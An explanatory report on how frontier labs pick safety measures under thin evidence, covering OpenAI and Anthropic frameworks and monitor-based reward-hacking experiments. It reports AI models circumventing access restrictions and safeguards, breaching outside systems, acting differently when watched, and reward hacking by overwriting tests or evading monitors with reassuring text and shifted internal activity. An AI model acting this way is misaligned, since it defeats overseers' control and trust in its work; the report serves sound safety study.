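# Choosing among unvalidated AI safety measures when evidence is scarce

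## What is a lab choosing among, and why is the evidence thin?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. They also spend money and effort on making their models less likely to cause harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or, at the extreme, pursuing goals that no human chose in ways that humans cannot stop. A safety measure is anything a lab does in training, testing or deployment to make such harm less likely. A lab's portfolio is the set of measures it adopts and the share of the budget each receives.

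No lab can adopt every safety measure, because there are so many and each takes computing power, staff or time that could go to another measure or to a better product. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) contains 831 entries drawn from 13 documents and sorts nearly all of them into 23 subcategories. Some entries surely overlap, since each document uses its own vocabulary, and many do not specify which risk they address. Most entries concern how an organisation runs itself, such as audits, risk registers and disclosure. There are fewer technical options. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes 17 technical safeguards and lists a limitation for each.

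### The main families of measures

A language model is first pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and developers can change the model by changing that collection. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that uses rules and machine-learning classifiers to remove documents related to biological threats, so that the model never acquires that knowledge. Developers can also add documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) mixed in synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well under temptation, and their models then chose bad actions much less often.

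After pretraining, labs train the model on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the answers, and the model learns to give the kind they rate highly. In a variant, a second AI model judges the answers, often against a written list of principles. Bengio and colleagues call the human version effective at teaching good behaviour, but what people approve of isn't always good for them, and models trained on approval sometimes flatter the user.

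Labs also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also produce bad behaviour far outside that set, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Several safety techniques therefore alter the reinforcement learning. For example, inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed, to keep that behaviour from generalising into bad character. Tice and colleagues count it among the best current defences against emergent misalignment.

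Interpretability research examines the numbers a model computes while answering a question and tries to work out what they represent. In 2025, Anthropic began studying its models' internals for signs of awareness of their own situation. The tools are still crude. Atticus Geiger of the interpretability company Goodfire warned at a July 2026 meeting that labelling a pattern inside a model "deception" is no evidence that the pattern does anything (summarised in FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026).

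In an audit, people other than the model's developers test the model and the protections around it, ideally before release. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models. An audit, like most interpretability work, produces information, which improves safety only if the lab acts on it.

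The last family, monitors and access limits, works while the model is running. A monitor is a classifier, a probe of the model's internals or a second model that flags suspect outputs or actions. Access limits restrict which networks, files and tools the model can reach. OpenAI expanded both in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company's system tracks a model's written reasoning and tool use, and staff halt the process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

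Labs combine these families so that one measure may catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, arranges them by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public uses it.

Safety measures can take money or compute, cause delays, or reduce model performance, a burden researchers call the safety tax. The added documents in *Alignment Pretraining* lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by two to four percentage points. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need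 to pause, although eWeek notes that Anthropic too had disclosed incidents in which its models reached real organisations during tests. A lab that accepts a safety tax can lose its market position to a competitor that doesn't, and Bengio and colleagues list this pressure among the main obstacles to managing AI risk.

### What it would mean to validate a measure

Validating a safety measure means establishing how much it changes the outcome that matters, in the setting where the lab will use it, compared with what the lab would otherwise do. Most published results meet part of this standard. *Alignment Pretraining* is a good paper to check against it because its experiment is more careful than most.

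Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and varied only the text about AI. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the third, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of its training text, in which AI systems behave badly, and for the fourth, a similar quantity in which they behave well. They then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each of which describes a scenario and offers one acceptable and one harmful action. On questions whose scenarios matched those documents, the model trained on ordinary text picked the harmful action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model with bad examples 51% and the model with good examples 9%. On the other questions, good examples cut the rate from 40% to 6%. The gap remained after the usual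 further training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were then 34% for ordinary text and 9% for good examples.

The experiment measured an effect that can be compared with two alternatives, doing nothing and filtering. Its weak points are the outcome and the setting. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting well over hours of work with real tools, and the researchers describe their results as measuring propensities rather than execution. Their models are far smaller than the ones labs sell, and they left out the heavy reinforcement learning that frontier models now go through. The experiment gives good reason to believe that pretraining text shapes behaviour, but nobody knows how much harm a frontier lab would avoid by adding such text.

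The same is largely true of other measures. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain and varies over time and between applications.

### Why better evidence is hard to get

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no record of catastrophes with and without a given measure. Lesser harms have occurred. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident like this proves that a particular set of controls can fail, but a handful of incidents is too few to estimate how often a lab's controls will fail next year, let alone how often a failure will lead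 to disaster. Researchers also cannot cause a disaster on purpose to see what stops it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that engineers in other fields may test a part until it breaks, but that nobody can ethically do this when the break might harm a whole civilisation.

Ruling out a low failure rate through ordinary testing takes many trials. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, which requires *n* to be at least roughly 3/*p*. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in ten million takes about 30 million, all of them representative of real use. Rates that low still matter because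 leading AI systems have 700 million or more weekly users, according to Bengio and colleagues. If 700 million users each made one request a week, a failure rate of one in ten million would mean about 70 failures every week.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that below some failure rate no benchmark of feasible size can certify safety, so other kinds of evidence are needed. The paper also argues that safety benchmarks have value, since adversarial tests have found real vulnerabilities and led to repairs. That seems right, because a lab can fix the faults a test finds, even though a clean result supports only a limited claim about rare faults.

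Evidence about safety measures can also go out of date quickly. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A careful study of a safety measure can easily take longer than the interval between two models, in which case its results describe a system the lab has already replaced.

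The existing studies are hard to combine because research groups tend to use their own models and their own questions. Even a shared benchmark would not be enough. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews existing benchmarks and finds them an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging safety in deployment. Navaie looked for outside checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, and the study's confidence interval allows a true share as high as 28%. Even then, most results would be supported only by the team that produced them.

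Evidence is also thin because pretraining experiments are expensive to repeat. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and the team could not afford to repeat its runs with different random starting points, so chance differences between runs remain unmeasured. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a clean test of a pretraining measure would need two that differ only in that measure. The obstacle is smaller for measures applied later. Monitors need no new pretraining run, and Tice and colleagues got most of their effect by adding documents only in the final 1% of base training. After the later training stages, that model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Cheap measures applied at the end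 of training may come to look better supported than expensive ones applied at the start simply because more people can afford to study them.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* summary describes work by Lu Wang of the University of Michigan. Wang compared how often models obeyed a developer's instruction when they were told that someone was watching and when they were not. The gap was wide, and it grew as the stated chance of observation rose. A safety measure that improves behavior only when a model thinks it is being watched would score well in the tests that labs know how to run.

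### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists distinguish risk from ambiguity. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the probabilities. A motor insurer, for example, cannot predict which drivers will crash, but it can estimate the crash rate reliably from years of records. Under ambiguity, the decision-maker cannot assign reliable probabilities to the possible states of the world. A lab in this position can still estimate a probability, but another competent person with the same evidence might give an estimate ten times as large, and the evidence would not show which was more accurate.

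Much of AI safety is closer to ambiguity. In commercial aviation, designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. Navaie argues that AI alignment cannot adopt such a target because it lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make the target meaningful. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It similarly acknowledged how hard it is to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

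The boundary between risk and ambiguity is not sharp, and a single portfolio can involve both. A lab can estimate fairly well how often a filter stops a known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) because it can try the attack thousands of times. It knows much less about attacks that nobody has invented yet, and almost nothing about how often a future model would conceal its aims. The usual way to choose under risk is to weight each outcome by its probability and take the option with the best average. A lab can do the same calculation under ambiguity, but the result may depend more on guessed probabilities than on evidence.

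Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A lab about to release a model faces the same dilemma and has less time to decide.

### Measures to deploy and research to fund

Deciding which measures to deploy differs from deciding which research to fund, though both use the same chips and often the same staff. For deployment, a lab needs to know what a measure will do for the present model and what burden it will impose. Research can be worth funding even if it protects nobody this year, as long as it might produce a better technique or change a later decision. Bengio and colleagues note that current interpretability and verification tools rarely compete with other methods in practice. This is a good reason not to rely on them for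 a release, but it doesn't justify ending their development. Content filters, by contrast, already reduce accidental harm and misuse, so a lab can sensibly run one even if it expects to learn nothing more from studying filters.

The two decisions overlap when an experiment could change what the lab deploys. A larger trial of alignment pretraining, for example, would be research spending, but its main purpose would be to help the lab decide whether to use the technique in its next model.

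### A training fix and a monitoring system

A lab might have to divide a fixed safety budget between two measures. The first, a training fix called T, changes what the model learns. It is cheap because it adds some text or instructions to training that would take place anyway. T works well if its effect generalises, meaning that good behaviour carries over from the training examples to the situations the model encounters in use. Otherwise, the model behaves well on cases that resemble its training, but the lab gets little protection in other cases.

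The monitoring system, M, checks what the model does in deployment and flags or stops suspect actions. It costs more because it must run for as long as the model does. It depends less on generalisation, since it responds to the model's actual behaviour and can work even if training has not produced the right disposition. It still depends on generalisation somewhat, because a monitor built to recognise familiar kinds of misconduct may miss a new one.

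In practice, alignment pretraining roughly resembles T, and its record on generalisation is mixed. Good examples improved the models' answers on topics that the added documents had not covered, but bad examples did not have a similar wider effect. Tice and colleagues also found that their method did not protect models against emergent misalignment. OpenAI's monitoring roughly resembles M. Its compute requirement is known to be about 20%, but how much serious harm it will prevent is unknown. The lab with one budget has to choose before it knows whether T will generalise to its own model and users, although the right choice depends heavily on this.

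## How do AI labs choose their safety measures now?

*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's stage-by-stage account of 18 November 2026, is based on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that safety doesn't depend on every layer working. A Japanese news report on the account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers: alignment work on the model itself, isolation through access limits, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring.

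OpenAI leans on different layers at different stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Wide availability to people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

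The company says it relies mainly on isolation during research, with monitoring as a backup, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm when models may not have finished their safety training. It adds that researchers run models in larger groups than the public does (OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow), and that training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

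Once OpenAI employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Strict isolation would prevent this use, so OpenAI relies more on the model behaving well and on monitoring it. After public release, some users deliberately try to make the model cause harm, and investigators look for patterns across several accounts. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

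### What limited internal use revealed in July 2026

OpenAI learned some of this from its own failures. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. After giving limited, monitored access to it inside the company, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

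Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During one internal evaluation, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then published its result. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a safeguard blocked the first attempt, the model worked around it, with that aim stated openly in its reasoning. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable, so a control that checks one action at a time may approve all of them.

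OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models got worse at this in long sessions.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

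OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using, which had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before publishing.

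This is good evidence that the safeguards help against the kinds of failure OpenAI had already seen. It is weaker evidence about new kinds, since OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same incidents that shaped them. OpenAI also notes that a replay may not reproduce the misbehaviour, because the model's behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed setting is not exact. The company published no detection rates and no separate result for each change, so a lab that could adopt only one of the four could not tell from the account which to choose.

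### The August pause and the price of monitoring

The breach of Hugging Face's systems also took place in July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it informally ranked as highest-risk, which was internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs. The breach was a serious failure, and it occurred in an evaluation that belonged to neither category.

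OpenAI first responded by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload before letting it resume. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards and gathered evidence of alignment. Many workloads involving Astra also remained paused until they met stricter isolation rules. OpenAI published a priority for restarting work, with safety and alignment research moving to the new environments first, but it did not publish one for choosing among safeguards.

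The expanded monitoring works in stages to save computing power. Detectors that use little of it inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

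OpenAI's estimate of a 20% overhead applies only to running monitored models, and the overhead varies substantially between workloads. If monitored work took up a quarter of a lab's computing power, a 20% overhead on that work would add 5% to the total. The August account gives no figure for the benefit, such as the share of serious incidents the new system would catch.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases

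The extra controls on Astra followed from OpenAI's frontier safety framework. Such a framework is a lab's published policy on severe risks, and it relies mainly on capability thresholds. The lab names a dangerous ability, describes a level of it that would require stronger protection, and tests its models for that level. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with the evaluation group METR on the original idea in 2023, explains that the purpose is to give a company reason to develop mitigations urgently, if its own policy treats training a model with certain capabilities as unsafe until those mitigations are in place.

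OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High, the company does not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. If a model under development reaches Critical, safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, which seems a sensible way to handle uncertainty about a capability.

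GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with required mitigations, and that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate ones in place in time. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before external launch.

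A threshold determines when a lab needs more protection and roughly how much, but not which measures should provide it. Two very different sets of measures could both "sufficiently minimise" a risk, and the lab would then be free to choose the cheaper or more familiar one.

A safety case is a structured argument that must also explain why the chosen measures are enough together, so that a critic can see which assumption it depends on most. OpenAI wants such an argument before frontier training runs continue, though it treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. Its September guidelines for them cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

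Anthropic's risk reports come close to the same form. In the first report under its current policy, from February 2026, Anthropic set out to assess catastrophic risk using what it knew about both its models' capabilities and its mitigations. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade oversight. Several later claims depend on this one, because seeing no sabotage is reassuring only if Anthropic would probably have noticed it.

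Anthropic also argues that a model trying to cause harm through Anthropic's internal systems would probably make several attempts, many of them where the company monitors. It therefore expects to detect at least one and to act before catastrophic harm follows. This argument is more informative than a list of safeguards because it identifies what must happen for monitoring to work. But repeated attempts make detection little more likely if they all exploit the same blind spot. The argument also supports having a monitor without showing that the money would do less good elsewhere.

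Anthropic's assessments of its own risks have become slightly less favorable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the models of summer 2025, judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. According to a blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later raised its rating for high-stakes misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, so any safety case that assumed complete coverage during that time would have been wrong.

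Outside reviewers can find such errors only if they see more than the lab's argument. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

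### Anthropic's bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay published by Anthropic, recommends that labs give priority to catching and correcting misalignment. It does so because its author doubts that, by the time human-level AI systems arrive, researchers will understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt at training will succeed.

The lab trains a model by ordinary methods and audits it several times with different techniques, such as examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit turns up a warning sign, researchers look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. They also monitor the model after deployment and can repeat the process if they notice a problem. No single check is reliable enough, but the author expects that about half a dozen, each built to a high standard and "largely-independent",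 would catch any plausible early system that was dangerously misaligned.

The argument depends on three judgements: that ordinary training could fail, that it can usually succeed after some correction, and that existing methods can detect a dangerous failure before it does irreversible damage. The essay's main support for the third is that researchers had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed. That evidence dates from 2025 and comes from less capable models. It also cannot rule out misalignment that escapes every method, because researchers would not have seen it.

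Anthropic is open about a second problem, selection pressure. Each time a lab changes a model because it failed an audit, it may select for models that pass the audit without being safe. Some invented numbers show why repeated failure should worry a lab. Suppose each training attempt produces an aligned model with probability *a*, aligned models always pass, and a misaligned one slips through with probability *m*. The chance that a model which has passed is misaligned is then

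(1 − *a*)*m* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*].

If *m* is 2% and half of all attempts succeed, this chance is about 2%. If only one attempt in 20 succeeds, it is about 28%, even though the audits are just as good. A long run of failures suggests that *a* is low, so a clean result after many failures deserves less trust than one on the first try. Retraining may also raise *m* by teaching the model to avoid the audits. The essay suggests that excellent and varied checks might remain reliable through thousands of loops, while a lab with only two or three checks could have problems after a handful of loops.

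The essay also proposes that researchers who know all the checks try to build a misaligned model that passes every one. Building such a model would expose a weakness in the checks, but failing to build one would be only limited evidence of safety, because many other misaligned models are possible. According to the essay, the approach will probably become less effective once models reason much better than people about AI safety.

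Bumpers reports that its approach had already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research portfolio. The essay favours detection and correction over deeper theory, but does not rank the checks or say how many researchers each should get.

### Do the labs rank their measures?

To rank its safety measures, a lab would want a rule for choosing between them, an estimate of what each contributes on its own, and an estimate of how much they overlap. The published documents contain fragments of each, but nothing close to a full ranking.

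OpenAI's division of safety measures by stage is the closest thing to a rule. 日本時事新聞 summarises it as relying on isolation and monitoring while a model's alignment is uncertain, and giving more weight to alignment and system-level controls as access widens. This helps in deciding which layer to rely on most, but not in choosing between two training techniques or judging when extra spending on monitoring would do more good than the same amount spent on isolation.

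Other choices rest on a plausible mechanism or a recent incident. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes a new rule from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The delay is meant to give people time to study the new model and to prevent it from immediately improving its successor. Amodei concedes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more discussed in the same post. These aims explain why a delay might help, but the quoted passage does not estimate how much the extra weeks would improve safety.

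Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) identified a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company then changed its practices. Choosing safeguards to address a diagnosed cause is better than adding them at random, but it directs money towards failures that have already happened.

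Some measures do have estimates of their separate effects. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between 20 April and 11 September, and declared the goal met in October. This is a rare published comparison with a standard fixed in advance. However, it compares two ways of finding flaws in one safeguard, and Anthropic both ran the test and judged the result.

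Labs test their monitors separately too. Anthropic's August report has a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. A monitor's detection rate in such a test is useful, but a lab would also need to know how many of the cases it caught would have been stopped by another layer.

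The public record is thinnest on whether different safety measures fail in the same cases. OpenAI's stated goal is for its layers to cover for one another, and the bumpers essay's is for checks to be largely independent. Neither OpenAI's document nor the essay estimates how often two layers would miss the same case.

### Learning from deployment instead of ranking

The best defence of the labs is that a ranking drawn up in advance would be of little use, because models change every few months and pre-deployment tests cannot anticipate every kind of behaviour. OpenAI argues that limited, monitored use reveals the failures that matter, after which a lab can pause, repair and resume before many people have access. On this view, a lab releases a model in stages partly to learn how it can fail. The July case supports this. A ranking of existing measures would not have put a monitor for whole sequences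 of actions near the top if nobody had yet seen why it was needed.

The defence works only if the first failure is small enough to survive. Restricting access limits the number of users, but an internal model may be able to reach source code and company infrastructure, and the Hugging Face breach happened before any public release. The lab must also react quickly. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since described a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, though a person still has to decide to give it.

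Limited deployment is also poor at revealing rare failures, because a small group of users produces too few sessions to rule them out. It can miss hidden failures too, because a model that misbehaved only once it had wider access would show no problems while access stayed narrow. The problem in the July case was unusually easy to diagnose because the model stated its intention openly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, accepts that iteration can work when a lab uses it to find the underlying problem, but he compares repeatedly patching individual symptoms to "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's four changes include both kinds of fix. Training the model to remember instructions addresses a cause, while a monitor may catch the resulting behaviour without removing the model's tendency towards it.

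Finally, a lab learns less from each incident if it makes several changes at once. Making four changes together was reasonable when the priority was to restore safe access, and it would be hard to justify delaying a useful safeguard to get a cleaner experiment. But OpenAI can still test the safeguards separately afterwards. It already has recorded situations in which its model misbehaved, and replaying them many times with one safeguard removed at a time would give a first estimate of how much each safeguard contributes and which ones catch the same cases.

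## What have direct comparisons of safety techniques found?

A direct comparison tests two or more techniques on the same model, task and outcome, as OpenAI could do with its replayed incidents. A few research teams have run such tests, mostly on small open models that anyone can retrain. The most detailed tests are about reward hacking. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda released a benchmark for this behavior in December 2025 and extended it during 2026.

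### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, to write Python solutions to medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and another 0.5 for correct formatting. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the average for that problem.

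The model was told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its answer. Because of a flaw in the environment, the model could write its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one and let a wrong answer receive full marks. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. In every unprotected training run, it learned the trick within about 100 steps. By the end, it used the trick to pass a wrong answer about 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

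The benchmark compared three remedies. A penalty subtracts 3 points from any answer that a monitor flags as a hack. Screening drops flagged answers from the training update, so the model is neither rewarded nor punished for them. Inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor, adds an instruction permitting the hack during training and removes it for testing.

Penalties and screening can work only as well as the monitor they rely on, so the team tested several. One had the correct label for every answer, and others had labels flipped at random to reduce accuracy to 90% or 70%. The team also tested a probe of the model's internal activity and a second language model acting as judge. They ran each condition three times.

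With the perfect monitor, penalties cut hacking to about 0% and screening cut it to 0.9%, and both models ended up better at coding than one trained with no loophole. The gap in hacking widened with imperfect monitors, rising above 20% in four screening runs but in only one of the same number of penalty runs. At equal monitor strength, screened models did about 2.3 percentage points better on the coding problems, because penalties punish good code after a false alarm, while screening only ignores it.

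Inoculation prompting protected inconsistently against hacking. In some runs the model rarely hacked once the instruction was removed, but in others it had learned the hack almost completely. The instruction that protected best also reduced coding performance the most. However, the benchmark measured only the hack, so a technique could score poorly on it and still keep the hack from generalising into bad character.

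### Why an 80% monitor beat a 90% monitor

The oddest result was that none of the probe's three penalty runs learned to hack, even though the probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training. With the randomly flawed monitor, which was 90% accurate, one run in three learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

Part of the explanation is that the 80% accuracy figure almost entirely measures how the probe treated code that didn't hack, because no probe-penalty run produced more than three successful hacks, out of roughly 51,000 answers. The probe raised many false alarms, but the figure barely measures the share of hacks it caught, which determines whether hacking is rewarded on balance.

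The random monitor missed one hack in ten. A caught hack kept the half point for formatting and a missed one earned 3.5 points, so the average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. An honest wrong answer normally earned 0.5, so hacking was still the better choice on problems the model could not solve. In the failed run, a few early misses were enough for the model to learn to hack. The researchers also suggested, but did not test, that the probe might respond to precursors of hacking and so discourage it before it began.

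Luck is another candidate. One failed run among six would land in the random monitor's group half the time by chance alone.

### What ten runs per condition changed

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps. The order of the results was the reverse of December's. This time most runs with an ordinary probe or judge penalty ended in hacking, and the randomly flawed monitors, at 90% and even 70% accuracy, matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

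Unlike random errors, a real monitor's blind spots follow a pattern that a model can learn to exploit during training. Models trained against the judge surrounded their hacks with reassuring text. With a judge, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without one. Models trained against the probe first used hacks that it already missed, and later shifted their internal activity so that the probe scored the same text as more innocent. Researchers worry more about the shift in internal activity because it may break other interpretability tools without leaving any sign in the answers.

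The two probes also differed in their training data, with the December probe trained on examples of this loophole and the new one on unrelated datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs and then repeated those runs, the model did not hack in any of them. On seven new runs the probe still suppressed hacking, but the model's internal activity drifted about as much as it had with the ordinary probe. So the December result may have been real for a probe trained on the kind of hack it needs to detect, though a lab seldom knows in advance what that will be.

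Penalties also lost their advantage over screening. With probes, the team now recommends screening, which stopped the internal drift entirely, although some runs still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start. With judges, screening did not help. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also led to more evasion, and at the most aggressive setting 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers.

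Two cheaper changes helped. The first was using more capable judges, which stayed more effective during training even though all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. The second was training on easier problems, which reduced hacking. Without any monitor, all runs hacked on the hard set and 60% did on the easy set. The payoffs may explain this difference. If a 90% monitor wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.2 + 3*s*, where *s* is the share of problems the model can solve, and a hack earns 0.8. Hacking therefore earns more reward when the model solves fewer than one problem in five, which was almost exactly its starting rate on the hard set.

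The follow-ups added two environments. In one, the model answers patients' questions and earns partial credit for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests. In the other, it writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing facts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at the ICLR conference, covers the coding and medical tasks. Its abstract reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, but it does not rank the interventions.

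In the November paper's medical task, an improved probe cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points and an improved judge cut it by 23.2, both down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On biographies, the judge cut the rate by 86.2 points, which eliminated the hacking, while the probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during the model's training, compared with 68% of those in the data used to train the probe. An earlier abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, for the ICML conference, put the improvement at "from 70-100% to 0%". The full text makes a more limited claim, that no method fully removed hacking without some effect on performance.

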